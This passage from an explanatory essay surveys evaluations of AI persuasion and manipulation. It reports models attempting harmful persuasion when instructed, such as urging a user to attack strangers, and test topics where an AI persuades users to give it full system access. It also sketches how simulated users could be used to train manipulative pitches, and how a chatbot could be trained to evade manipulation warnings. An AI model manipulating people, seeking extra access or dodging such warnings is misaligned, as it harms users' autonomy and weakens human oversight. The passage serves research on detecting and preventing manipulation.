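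Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* by measuring whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, a model is told to persuade a simulated user over several turns, and a third model judges whether it tried. The 600 topics range from the merits of cake over pie to kidnapping people for ransom. They argue that attempts matter because, with the worst crimes, even a very low success rate would do serious damage.

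Many leading models tried to persuade users when instructed to. GPT-4o mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. After the researchers reported their results to Google, it quickly cut the rate at which Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade people on extreme topics by more than 50 percentage points. Tests like this can therefore lead to fixes even if they don't measure harm.

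One group of topics in the test concerns weakening human control, for example by persuading the user to give the AI full access to a computer system. An AI agent might need to persuade people in this way to extend its permissions. But the researchers supply the goal, so the test shows whether a model will obey a bad instruction, not whether it would seek access unprompted.

| Test | Who plays the user | Length | What counts as success |
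|---|---|---|---|
| Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro | 610 people, some of whom only read flashcards | One conversation | People change their opinion, donate or sign a petition |
| MakeMeSay, as xAI uses it | A version of Grok 3 Mini | Up to 15 turns | The other model says the codeword |
| CogManip | GPT-4o | 4 turns | No pass mark: an AI judge scores the manipulation it sees |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | A language model | Several turns | The tested model tries to persuade |

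Only Google's test shows whether a model influenced a person. The others are easy enough to repeat with every new model, but a model with a low score could still influence people in ways the test doesn't count. The larger Google study also raised this possibility.

### When a test could train a manipulator

Better simulated people could combine the realism of a human trial with the speed of a benchmark. But a 2026 online discussion of "cognitive security", people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions, raised the serious problem that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show how to use AI to influence them.

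If researchers built a simulated insurance customer that reacted just as real customers do, a tester could run an assistant against it and report how often the customer ended up with the wrong plan. A dishonest seller could run 10,000 sales pitches against the same simulated customer, keep the best hundred, write variations on them and repeat the process until the pitch was ready, without approaching a real person. One participant in the discussion concluded that a test has to be good enough to detect danger but not good enough to train on.

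The British political trial's predictor of persuasive replies was built for research, but anyone with similar data could use the method for propaganda.

A defender of simulations replied that large companies gain little from them, because they can already experiment on their own users. Outside evaluators have no users, so simulations help them more, and also let them test every company's model on the same conversations. This argument is convincing for large companies but less so for fraudsters or small propaganda groups, who have few users and would gain as much as the evaluators.

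A test's danger depends on what it measures and who can get it. Google has published everything needed to repeat its human study, but anyone who wanted to train on it would have to recruit thousands of people. Kowal and colleagues released their test too, but it rewards a model for trying to persuade, whether or not it succeeds, so a manipulator would learn little from it about what works. An accurate simulated person would be a much greater risk. Its makers could limit that risk by keeping it on their own servers, letting approved evaluators submit models, and returning only a final score, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the simulation's accuracy.

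Tools that protect people have a similar weakness. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw live warnings that named the chatbot's tactics and explained what its aim might be. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards that aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

This is one of the most encouraging results in the field, and Smith and colleagues point out that little other work tries to protect people during a conversation. But a developer could use the same warnings as a training signal and reward a chatbot for influencing people without triggering the warnings. A company steering its customers would also have little reason to install them. The warnings would be more useful in separate software that the customer controlled, like an agent advocate.

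Simulations are least useful for effects that take months, such as dependence. Participants in the discussion mostly agreed that studying these effects requires real people. One pointed to a study that paid randomly chosen Facebook users to stop using the site and measured how they felt afterwards. Another warned that in a few years too few people may be willing to live without AI to form a comparison group.

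### How much of the fear has been covered

The table compares the seven conditions for the full fear with the arguments, experiments and rules described in this and earlier sections.

| Condition | Argued in writing | Measured in experiments | Covered by a company or legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of psychology | Yes | Yes, with stories, games and laboratory choices | None of these rules limits it |
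| Knowledge of the particular person | Yes | In part, from interviews and surveys but not years of personal records | In part, by data protection law and the EU code's mention of personalised targeting |
| Skill in influence | Yes | Yes, mostly in single conversations | In part, by Google's exploratory threshold, xAI's word game and the EU's ban |
| A position between people and their systems, with permission to act | Yes | In part, by counts of use and an hour of work with an agent | In part, by EU orders that decide which assistants get access |
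| No easy way round and no independent check | Yes | In part, by studies of lost skills and of experts who adopted an agent's arguments | In part, by EU rules on competition and moving data |
| Something that does the steering | Yes | In part, though researchers usually supplied the aim | In part, by rules on misuse and loss of control, and the EU's ban |
| The same influence across many people | Yes | Hardly, beyond elections and errors that models share | In part, by the EU code and OpenAI's monitoring |
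| All seven together | Rarely | No | No |

Experiments and safety rules both focus on how well an AI can influence people, probably because a researcher can test a conversation in an afternoon. Rules on an assistant's position between people and digital systems come mainly from competition law, which has different aims and is enforced by different officials from the safety rules. The Commission's order on Android will let rival assistants read messages and operate other apps, as Gemini can. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation without giving it any of those abilities. A regulator could therefore approve an assistant's access, and a safety team could approve its conversation, without anyone testing the two together.

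None of the studies described here followed people for months while they used one assistant that remembered them, had access to many of their services and could act for them. The companion trials lasted weeks but involved only conversation. The analysts' agent did real work, but for about an hour and without a history of the user. The research on Claude covered many real conversations but examined each one separately.

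Researchers could fill much of this gap by extending the coin flip from the analysts' experiment. Volunteers would use an assistant for six months to handle their mail, bookings and small purchases, knowing that it might sometimes favour one option over another. It would do this only when two options were about equally good, so nobody would lose by following its advice, and a coin flip would decide which one it favoured. Half the assistants would remember their users, and half would start afresh each week. If memory raised the share of people who took the favoured option from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 choices in each group to detect the difference reliably, and somewhat more because one person's choices tend to be alike. Several hundred volunteers could provide enough choices, far fewer people than the British political trial recruited. Recruiting them would probably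 be harder, because they would have to give researchers access to their mail and bank accounts for half a year.
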